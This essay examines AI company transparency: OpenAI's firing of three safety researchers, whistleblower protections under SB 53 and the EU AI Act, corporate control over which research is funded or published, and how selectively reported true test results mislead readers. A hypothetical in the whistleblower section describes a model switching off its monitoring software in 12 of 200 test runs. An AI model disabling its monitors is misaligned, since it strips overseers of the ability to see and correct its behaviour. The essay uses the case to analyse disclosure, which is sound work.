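On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The three say they had warned colleagues about new model designs that would weaken *monitorability*, the ability to spot misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works.

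The dismissals followed a leak. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had helped METR read the agents' logs. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete themselves. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

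The researchers answered on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they were the source of the leak, and say the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree limits on unmonitorable designs. Greenblatt also denies passing confidential information to reporters. The letter gives a separate explanation for each of them:

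- Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies on dealing with METR, which the company was still developing while the investigation went on.
- Balesni discussed his work with outsiders with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email because OpenAI had given it to her for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

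They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve monitorability, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express published in full. The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that it has never fired anyone for doing so, and that it would remain very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI later told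 the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. It also said that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke. In a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak says he got no details either, and nothing in writing, and was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The letter also mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which the researchers say OpenAI never raised with them. The deleted Signal messages might have cleared Korbak and Balesni or confirmed the company's suspicions, so both sides have less evidence without them. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, which may well be true.

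Some of the public evidence favours OpenAI's account. It fired the three during a leak investigation, and it tolerates a good deal of dissent, since 394 of its employees signed a petition for slowing frontier AI development. But the three had pressed for limits on designs that could make OpenAI's models more capable, and two of them had worked on an investigation that embarrassed the company. Both explanations could be partly true if OpenAI enforced a real rule more strictly against people it found inconvenient. Testing that would require knowing how it treated other staff who messaged outsiders on Signal or opened an executive's email by mistake.

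On 29 October, Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, why that justified firing them, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September. For example, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak only to certain staff. The three researchers also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge.

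### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

Staff who see a colleague fired rarely see the evidence behind the decision. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over an alleged leak, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove that a firing like this was retaliation, and they think other staff decide for themselves why it happened.

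Those conclusions can be reasonable even if the dismissal was justified. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that her company punishes people for talking to outside reviewers. She thinks a dismissal like this one has a 50% chance of happening if the company does this, and a 10% chance if it doesn't, because companies also fire people who have leaked secrets. After the dismissal, her estimate that the company punishes such contact should rise to about 36%. Strong evidence of a leak would bring it most of the way back down, but the company keeps that evidence to itself.

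When a company fires people for mishandling information without explaining what they did, even an engineer who fully trusts the company can't be sure what might get her fired. Her safest response is to avoid anything that might resemble what they did, including conversations the company would have been happy for her to have. Korbak et al. say their former colleagues can no longer tell which normal conduct might get them fired.

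Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that people still at OpenAI were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Such fear plausibly makes staff less willing to speak up, but these are second-hand accounts from people in a dispute with the company, and they don't show how many staff have changed their behaviour.

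Companies have legitimate reasons for saying little about why they dismissed someone. OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. Publishing an allegation might also invite a lawsuit or reveal the secret that a confidentiality rule was meant to protect. But a company could show its evidence to an independent person whom staff trust, and that person could tell staff whether the evidence supported the dismissal.

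### The case for enforcing secrecy

A company must be able to dismiss people who give away its secrets, including people who work on safety. If raising a concern made someone impossible to fire, any employee under investigation could protect herself by raising one. Leaks can also damage safety work. Korbak and colleagues say the article in The Information set back their efforts on monitorability, and a company that expects outside reviewers to pass on its designs will show them less.

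In its agreement with METR, announced in October 2026, Anthropic accepts much of this argument. The agreement gives METR's staff "employee-like access", and Anthropic has told its employees to share information with them. It excludes some categories of information, including model architectures, because of a high risk of leaks. An Anthropic employee can therefore know before talking to METR's staff that they may discuss a failed safety test but not the model's architecture.

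The dispute at OpenAI is partly about whether staff had guidance like this. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was developing some of them in real time. Dated copies of the policies would do much to settle that point, though they would not show whether OpenAI applied the rules evenly. OpenAI could probably publish them without revealing a model design or anyone's personal details.

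### What the law protects

Two laws meant to protect AI staff who report problems were in force at the end of 2026. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that train the largest models. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 EU whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. A third measure, the US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still a bill.

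| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and directive | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Pending in November 2026 |
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Staff, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
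| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, or failure to respond to a specific danger |
| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | The company's reporting channel, a public authority or, in some conditions, the public | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or people in the company with power to act |

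A danger must be severe to qualify under SB 53, which defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The employee only needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to their directors every quarter.

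*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection and weakening safeguards. The narrow definition of a covered employee matters because people outside the safety team often notice problems. Product engineers, salespeople and contractors may see a dangerous failure without being responsible for assessing that kind of risk.

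The EU rules cover many more people. An employee can report to an authority without first using the company's own channel. She can go public if she has reported to an authority and it has failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent. If she shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that the report was not the cause. The protection comes through member states' national laws, so it probably offers little to someone employed in San Francisco.

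The federal bill would cover contractors and former employees across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. California's law might also change because of a separate federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to one sponsor's office, this bill would bring state laws on frontier safety under federal control.

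### Telling an outside reviewer about a poor result

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests whether a new model will switch off the software that monitors it, and the model does so in 12 of 200 runs. Her manager leaves the result out of the draft system card. She mentions the result to a reviewer from a nonprofit evaluating the model under a contract with the company, and the company fires her for disclosing confidential information.

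SB 53 probably covers her if her job is to assess this kind of risk, but probably not a product engineer who found the same result by chance. She would also need reasonable cause to believe that the result revealed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company had broken the Act. A failure in 6% of test runs may not show such a danger. The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the company has not yet published the system card.

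Even if she meets both requirements, SB 53 doesn't protect her for telling the reviewer. The reviewer is neither a public authority nor her manager, and working in the company's offices doesn't make the reviewer a company employee. The law would have protected her if she had sent the same information to the attorney general.

An employee fired after talking to a reviewer has a better case if she complained to her manager first, because that complaint could be a protected report and she could argue that it contributed to her dismissal. The company would then have to prove that it would have fired her for the conversation with the reviewer alone, and the conversation makes that easier to prove.

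She would have more options in Paris, where she could report a suspected breach of the AI Act directly to a public authority. The directive covers breaches that are very likely to happen as well as those that already have. But a private conversation with the reviewer would still not normally count as a protected report. It would if the company had appointed the reviewer's organisation to run its internal reporting channel, which the directive allows. The US federal bill would not protect this conversation either, because it does not cover reports to outside reviewers.

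For this conversation, her main protection is the company's permission. An instruction to share information with the reviewer, like the one Anthropic gave its staff about METR, would make it much harder for the company to claim she had broken a rule. The instruction should be in writing and name the kinds of results she may discuss and the channels she may use. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI fired him over how he did it.

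## How companies decide which research to fund and publish

Even a researcher who doesn't fear dismissal depends on her employer for the money and data to do a study, and usually for permission to publish it. Companies control publication through *publication review*, an internal process in which reviewers can approve a paper, reject it, delay it or ask for changes. Managers make funding decisions earlier, and if they give a question no staff time, computing power or access to user data, nobody at the company will answer it.

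### Why a refused study leaves less trace

Rejecting or softening a paper at publication review leaves evidence. Suppose a researcher finds that firms hire fewer junior staff after they adopt her employer's model. If reviewers reject her paper, she still has the draft, the data and their comments, and several colleagues know the result. If they instead ask her to open with a rise in productivity and move the fall in hiring to an appendix, the published version would still include every figure, but anyone who compared it with the draft would see the change.

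If her manager had rejected the study at the start, the only trace might be a one-page proposal or someone's memory of a meeting. The company would have no finding to hide, and it could truthfully say it had no evidence that its model reduces hiring.

Suppose two companies could each study the same 40 questions. Half would produce welcome findings and half unwelcome ones, and managers can guess which. Company A funds all 40 studies, but its publication review approves only 16 of the welcome findings and 4 of the unwelcome ones. Company B funds only those 20 studies and publishes them all. Readers see the same 20 findings from both companies. An auditor would find 16 rejected papers with unwelcome findings in Company A's files, but no rejected papers in Company B's.

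Managers can't predict a study's findings perfectly, so refusing to fund studies is a cruder way to avoid bad news than rejecting finished papers. It is also harder to condemn, because every company turns down some good research ideas. Researchers who have seen papers with unwelcome findings rejected may stop proposing similar studies, leaving not even a written proposal as a record.

### OpenAI's economic research team

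OpenAI has published research that could alarm people about their jobs. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), its researchers and an outside economist estimated that for about 80% of American workers, language models could affect at least a tenth of their tasks. The estimate also makes the models OpenAI sells look useful, so it is hard to say whether the company would have found it unwelcome.

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, he wrote that the company was so high-profile, and its outputs "reviewed from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything important to him. This could describe a slow review process that involves many people and treats good and bad news alike. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team. The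 team's economists moved to a group under the company's first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji.

According to Gizmodo, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a former political adviser known for damage control. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, left in September 2025 and now works at METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

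WIRED made the dispute public in December 2025 in *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Its sources said OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as evidence that AI might replace certain jobs, and that at least two members of the economic research team had left over this. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

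Shortly after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff on Slack about research on "hard subjects". Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* quotes part of the memo. Kwon did not want the company to avoid these subjects, but he argued that it should build solutions as well as publish research. His reason was that OpenAI puts AI into the world as well as studying it, so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes".

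WIRED quoted Cunningham's message and Kwon's memo, but the central allegation, that OpenAI held back negative findings, comes from four people WIRED did not name. An economist who had worked with OpenAI, also unnamed, said the company increasingly published work that glorified its technology. The public accounts don't identify a finished paper that OpenAI rejected. Kwon's memo is consistent with the allegation, but a manager who sincerely wanted more practical research could have written the same thing.

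The reporting line is a stronger reason for concern. Lehane's job is to improve OpenAI's standing with governments and the public, which an unwelcome finding about jobs could damage. Chatterji also takes part in the company's advocacy. In October 2025 he signed the foreword to an OpenAI policy document (2025) arguing that access to AI should be a right, so a researcher who brings him a bad result is reporting it to someone who has publicly argued for spreading the technology.

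The team has since described its work differently. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* lists layoffs and disruption among the subjects the economists study and says their role is to "proactively measure and inform, but not overclaim". This suggests that OpenAI hasn't banned whole topics, but it doesn't show how the company handles unwelcome results on them.

### The studies Chris Lehane reportedly stopped

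A more specific allegation followed on 30 April 2026, when the New York Times published an essay by the journalist Jasmine Sun about fears of mass job losses. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, summarises what her sources told her about OpenAI. They said that Lehane had killed or sidelined research on five subjects:

- the environmental effects of AI
- the gender gap in ChatGPT use
- the divide between urban and rural users
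- how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts.

All of these claims come from unnamed people. Lehane spoke to Sun on the record and, according to Saunders, did not deny that some kinds of research had lost priority. He presented the change as a choice of method, saying, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Sun's sources said more bluntly that OpenAI would not release anything about a problem until it had a solution.

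Sun writes in *notes on AI, labor, and China* that she interviewed more than 50 people over two and a half months. Only some of them could have known about OpenAI's internal decisions. She had a plausible reason not to name them, since she told Truex in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* that people at AI companies had urged her to report on the economic risks but could not speak publicly because of their employers' restrictions.

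"Killed or sidelined" could mean that OpenAI suppressed finished results, abandoned half-finished projects or never started them. Saunders infers from Sun's reporting that the company produced long-run forecasts and chose not to publish them. He accepts that forecasting the long-term effects of such a new technology may be premature, which would be reasonable grounds for stopping.

The gender gap is a harder case because OpenAI had already published something about it. In September 2025, its economists, including Cunningham, released a large study of ChatGPT use with the Harvard economist David Deming. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), they found that rapid uptake had eased or even erased gaps between men and women and between countries. OpenAI may have thought this study answered the question. Or it may have been happy to publish good news about the gap but less keen to look closer.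 Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what the later study was meant to add.

A rule against publishing problems without solutions would distort the published record even if OpenAI applied it sincerely. Favorable findings need no solution, so the rule would delay only unfavorable ones. It would also delay the worst findings longest, since severe problems are often the hardest to solve. If a company found ten problems and solved three, readers would learn of only those three, and outsiders who might have solved the other seven wouldn't know about them.

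OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper fits this pattern. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's global affairs team wrote it, and that it described many of the expected economic effects of superintelligence and proposed ways to address them. Saunders objects that OpenAI proposed remedies while withholding studies that might have shown whether those remedies addressed the real problems. His argument is strong if Sun's sources are right, though he doesn't claim to know what the studies would have found.

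He contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which published research on users who regretted following Claude's advice and an experiment in which junior engineers using Claude Code worked little faster and understood their work less well. An AI company can evidently publish such findings and stay in business. But Anthropic's reputation depends partly on candour, as Saunders points out, so some of these findings may have been less unwelcome to it than to a competitor. We also can't tell from them what Anthropic has left unpublished.

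### Whether outsiders can fill the gap

University economists could study some of the questions that companies avoid, but the companies have the best data and can pay far more. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) reports that fairly junior jobs at AI companies can pay $300,000 a year or more, and that senior researchers can earn up to $925,000. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired prominent economists. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, said he hoped the companies did not want economists only to promote their views or add to the hype.

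PhD students can start choosing research that appeals to AI companies before they work there. Sun told 80,000 Hours that a friend doing a PhD in AI at Berkeley said about half her cohort was leaving early for jobs at AI companies, and that students chose dissertation topics to appeal to those employers. This is one student's account, and it concerns computer scientists rather than economists. If it is typical, companies influence which questions universities study without refusing any proposal.

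Hiring is a secondary reason that academic economics has been slow to study AI. Exame also cites economists' scepticism and how little AI has shown up so far in unemployment and GDP figures. In a University of Chicago survey, only 11% of leading economists agreed that AI would substantially raise unemployment in rich countries over the next decade.

In June 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Economic Research Exchange, in which selected outside researchers study AI's economic effects. Its charitable arm, the OpenAI Foundation, calls the question of who gains from AI's value central in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*. How much OpenAI's support for outside research helps depends on who chooses the questions and whether the researchers can publish without the company's consent. If OpenAI chooses the questions and can block publication, the researchers face the same constraints as its staff,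 except that their salaries don't depend on the company.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google DeepMind's restrictions seem to have more to do with competition. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made publishing harder. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Extracts in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describe a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and say that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One current researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its 2017 transformer research, which underlies ChatGPT and most of its rivals.

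An embargo on all strategic papers can reduce the value of unwelcome results more than welcome ones, even though it applies equally to both. A useful technique is still useful six months later, but a warning about a model's weakness may be published only after the company has replaced the model.

Some of the scientists described decisions that did depend on the result. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, they said the company had held back work showing Google's models performing worse, but also work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which Google might have been glad to publicise. This suggests that managers wanted to avoid trouble of any kind, though users of either company's models still lost information about their flaws.

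The evidence is a few decisions recalled by unnamed scientists, so it can't show whether DeepMind rejects unwelcome papers more often than welcome ones. But like the OpenAI case, it directly concerns research on AI systems.

### Meta's research on its users

There is more evidence about Meta, because lawsuits have forced the company to disclose internal documents and former staff have testified under their own names. This evidence concerns social media and virtual reality, not the behaviour of AI models, so it can show how a company may handle unwelcome research but not how often AI developers handle it that way.

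In November 2025 Reuters reported on a court filing by American school districts that are suing Meta. The filing describes Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta called off further work and told staff that hostile media coverage had tainted the results. Some of its researchers defended the findings internally. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

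His objection has some merit. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who expect to feel better may say that they do. But a study in which people felt no different would have the same weakness, and if Meta had accepted one of those, that would suggest it objected to the result rather than the method. The school districts also chose which passages to quote, and they want to win. Meta did not block every finding of this kind. In 2025 academics and Meta researchers published a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 election, which found that leaving Facebook or Instagram slightly improved users' emotional state.

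In September 2025 Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. He had earlier told the Washington Post about an interview in Germany in which a teenager said strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his boss ordered the recording and written notes deleted. Meta answered that privacy rules require companies to delete data about children under 13 if it was collected without a parent's consent. That could justify deleting the recording, but it is less clear why it would prevent Meta from keeping an anonymous note that a child had faced this danger.

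Meta also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in this part of its business since the start of 2022, which shows that it did not stop all such research. But readers can infer little about how Meta selected studies without knowing how many it refused and what the approved ones found.

### When ignorance is safer in court

Sattizahn and other former staff blamed much of the pressure on Meta's lawyers. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal research, including a slide about Instagram making some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Dozens of US states later sued Meta, using its own research against it. The Washington Post reported that after the leak Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive studies of young people in virtual reality.

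Casper and colleagues' argument about engineers' written warnings applies more strongly to research, because a study can establish a danger that nobody was sure of. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner made a similar point about toxic products in 1997. People who sue usually have to prove that the product caused their injury, so a manufacturer that never tests for long-term harm makes their case harder to prove.

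An invented example shows how strong the incentive can be. A company thinks there is a 20% chance that its chatbot harms some users. A study would show whether it does, and fixing the harm would cost $50 million.

| Choice | If the chatbot is harmful | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Don't study it | 10% chance of losing $200 million in court | $4 million |
| Study it and change nothing | 50% chance of losing $400 million | $40 million |
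| Study it and fix the harm | Pay $50 million for the fix | $10 million |

If the company studies the harm and does nothing, its court losses rise, because its own research helps to prove the case and a jury may punish it for knowing. Not studying the harm is the cheapest choice by $6 million, before counting the cost of the study, but it leaves users exposed.

The law also gives companies a reason to study harms, because American courts can hold a manufacturer responsible for dangers it should have discovered as well as those it knew about. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. If a jury treated the failure to study the chatbot as negligence, and the company's chance of losing rose from 10% to 40%, the expected cost of not studying the harm would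 be $16 million. Studying and fixing it would then be cheaper.

To hold a company liable for not running a study, somebody has to show that a reasonable company would have run it. This is easier when the risk is already well known, so the duty to investigate is probably weakest for new harms, where research would teach the most. American courts are also still working out how far product liability law covers chatbots. Regulation can require research more directly. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and assess systemic risks. These developers can't lawfully leave those risks unstudied, though they still have some freedom to decide what to test and how thoroughly.

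Liability probably explains little about OpenAI's economists. Someone who loses a job to automation would struggle to sue the model's developer, whatever the developer's research showed. A forecast of job losses is more of a political risk, because it could lead to new taxes or regulation. Research on emotional dependence or dangerous advice is closer to Meta's situation, since an injured user could sue.

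### Testing the companies' reasons

Companies have good reasons to refuse some research besides protecting trade secrets and dangerous details. A paper may be bad, and a weak study from a famous company can mislead more people than one from a university. Publishing a security flaw before anyone has fixed it can help attackers, so researchers who find one commonly give the developer a set period, often 90 days, before they publish. Kwon's wish to offer solutions along with problems partly resembles this practice, but the set period ends whether or not the developer has a solution.

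Each reason predicts something about how reviewers behave.

| Reason given | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Reviewers cut the method but leave the result | They allow similar details in papers with good news |
| Dangerous detail | The company gives the full result to a public authority | It tells nobody outside |
| Weak study | Reviewers reject welcome findings with the same flaws | They ask for a repeat only when the result is bad |
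| Remedy not ready | Reviewers set a publication date and keep to it | The delay has no end |

Applying these tests requires access to drafts and review comments. For example, Hindustan Times reports that METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings from a pilot in which METR researchers worked inside the company. An outsider who sees only the redacted version can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting a model design or its reputation.

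Comparing approval rates would help show whether a company's publication review tends to block unwelcome findings. Suppose a company's researchers submit 40 papers with welcome findings and 20 with unwelcome ones, and reviewers approve 32 of the first group (80%) and 8 of the second (40%). The gap could reflect bias against unwelcome findings, or the unwelcome papers may have been weaker. To check, the company could ask outside experts to rate each paper's methods without seeing the results.

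| Experts' rating | Welcome papers approved | Unwelcome papers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 27 of 30 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Weak | 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Quality explains only part of the gap. A larger share of the unwelcome papers are weak, but reviewers approved 90% of the sound welcome papers and only half of the sound unwelcome ones. The company would need to check whether the rejected papers contained more secrets or dangerous details. It should also compare delays and requested changes, because a reviewer can delay a paper for a year or require the removal of its main finding and still approve it.

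Someone also has to decide which findings are unwelcome, and *GPTs are GPTs* shows how debatable that can be. The people who classify the papers should not know which ones the reviewers approved. With only ten sound papers that have unwelcome findings, reclassifying two or three could change the approval rate considerably.

Even a company with equal approval rates could be avoiding unwelcome findings. Company B in the earlier example approved every paper its researchers wrote because it had already declined to fund the studies likely to produce unfavorable results. To detect this, auditors would need a log of all research proposals, including the refused ones, with the researchers' expected findings recorded at the time of each proposal.

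## How a true report misleads when its selection rule is hidden

A log of refused proposals helps only people who can get inside the company. Everyone else has only the published report, and can usually check at most whether its statements are true. A rule against false statements doesn't stop an author from choosing a conclusion first and then selecting true statements that support it. For example, a company that wants to call its model safe can run ten tests, accurately describe the six that the model passed, and leave out the four it failed.

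California's SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but nobody can show that reporting only the six passes is misleading without first finding out about the four failures.

### The clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer may make only true statements, but he can leave facts out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the buyer must raise her estimate of the chance of a diamond each time she hears a fact like this, an arguer with enough facts to choose from can make her believe anything.

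Yudkowsky answers that the buyer has learned both that the box has a blue stamp and that the arguer chose to mention it. How much she should change her mind depends on the arguer's selection rule. The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A game show contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides $100,000, and the host then opens another door onto an empty room. Her best choice depends on the host's rule, even though she sees the same empty room in each case. If he always opens another door to an empty room, she should switch to the remaining door. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the money, she should keep her original door.

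*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a 2019 blog post by Zack M. Davis, works through one of Yudkowsky's examples. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If she would have reported those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If she reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

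### Six passes in ten tests

The same arithmetic applies to the company with ten tests. Suppose a safe model passes each test with probability 0.9, an unsafe model passes each with probability 0.6, and the result of one test doesn't affect another. Each pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

A reader who thinks the company ran only six tests raises 1.5 to the sixth power and gets odds of about 11 to 1 in favour of "safe". The full record also has four failures, which divide those odds by 256, giving about 22 to 1 in favour of "unsafe". Leaving out even one failure changes the odds considerably, because it takes more than three passes to offset it.

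A reader may know that the company reports every pass and no failures, but not know how many tests it ran. She then has to work out how likely exactly six passes would be for each possible number of tests.

| Tests run | Chance of exactly six passes if safe | If unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 5% |
| 7 | 37% | 13% |
| 8 | 15% | 21% |
| 9 | 4% | 25% |
| 10 | 1% | 25% |

If she thinks these five numbers are equally likely, she can add up each column and compare the totals. The six passes favour "safe" by only about 1.2 to 1, so she has learned almost nothing. If she thinks the company was equally likely to have run any number up to 20, the six passes favour "unsafe" by about 1.5 to 1, because six would often be a poor result. The essay *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes the general point that weak evidence for a claim can reasonably lower a reader's belief in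 it once she allows for filtering.

A company could instead use a rule of showing exactly six passes whenever it has at least six. After ten tests, a safe model would nearly always have enough passes and an unsafe one would 63% of the time, so a report of six passes favours "safe" by about 1.6 to 1. After 20 tests, either model would almost certainly have enough, so the same report provides almost no evidence about safety.

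### Critics select too

A critic who got hold of the record and published only the four failures would be just as truthful as the company. Her readers would be right to favour "unsafe", but they would put the odds at 256 to 1 when the full record supports only 22 to 1.

A source's motive isn't enough reason to ignore its evidence. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" to dismiss arguments one dislikes. Someone annoyed by an argument has usually taken a side already and knows that side's best points, so she has no reason to assume there are more she hasn't heard. He advises more caution when hearing a one-sided case on an unfamiliar subject, and most people reading a safety report on a new model are in that position.

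Courts deal with selective evidence by hearing two opposed sides, assuming that one of them will have a motive to present each piece of evidence. This works less well for AI companies, since a critic can't present test results she has never seen. Comparing reports from several companies won't help much either if they all leave out the same kind of finding.

Davis is most worried about that kind of shared selection, because it can arise among honest people who face the same penalties. In his model, a community punishes anyone who mentions more than one awkward fact for every three convenient ones. Nine facts are relevant to an issue, and three are convenient, three awkward and three neutral. If each person mentions a different awkward fact, all three become known, though people hear each of them a third as often as the other facts. On his measure of how well the community can decide, this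 scores 3.03, compared with 3.17 if people reported everything evenly and 2.58 if nobody mentioned an awkward fact. He warns readers not to take his invented assumptions too seriously, but the example suggests that tolerating a little bad news from each person is much better than tolerating none.

### Why silence should give a company away

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that a seller who can prove a product's quality will reveal it, even if the quality is poor. Buyers know that a seller with good news would have shared it, so they assume that a silent seller's product is poor.

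Suppose many AI companies have each measured their model's safety on a scale from 0 to 100, with scores spread evenly. At first, only those above 90 publish. The silent companies then average 45, so a company with a score of 60 is better off publishing than letting people assume 45. Once every company above 45 has published, the rest average 22.5, and those above 22.5 have a reason to publish too. This continues until every company scoring above 0 has a reason to publish, and people can take silence to mean a score of 0. Economists call this process *unravelling*. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains it using students who decide whether to reveal their grades.

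Unravelling requires a company to have a result, be able to prove it without loss, and care about its reputation. If publishing hurts a company as much as losing 10 points of reputation, perhaps because it reveals a trade secret, companies with scores below 20 stay silent. Readers must also know that the company has a result.

### When readers can't tell whether a result exists

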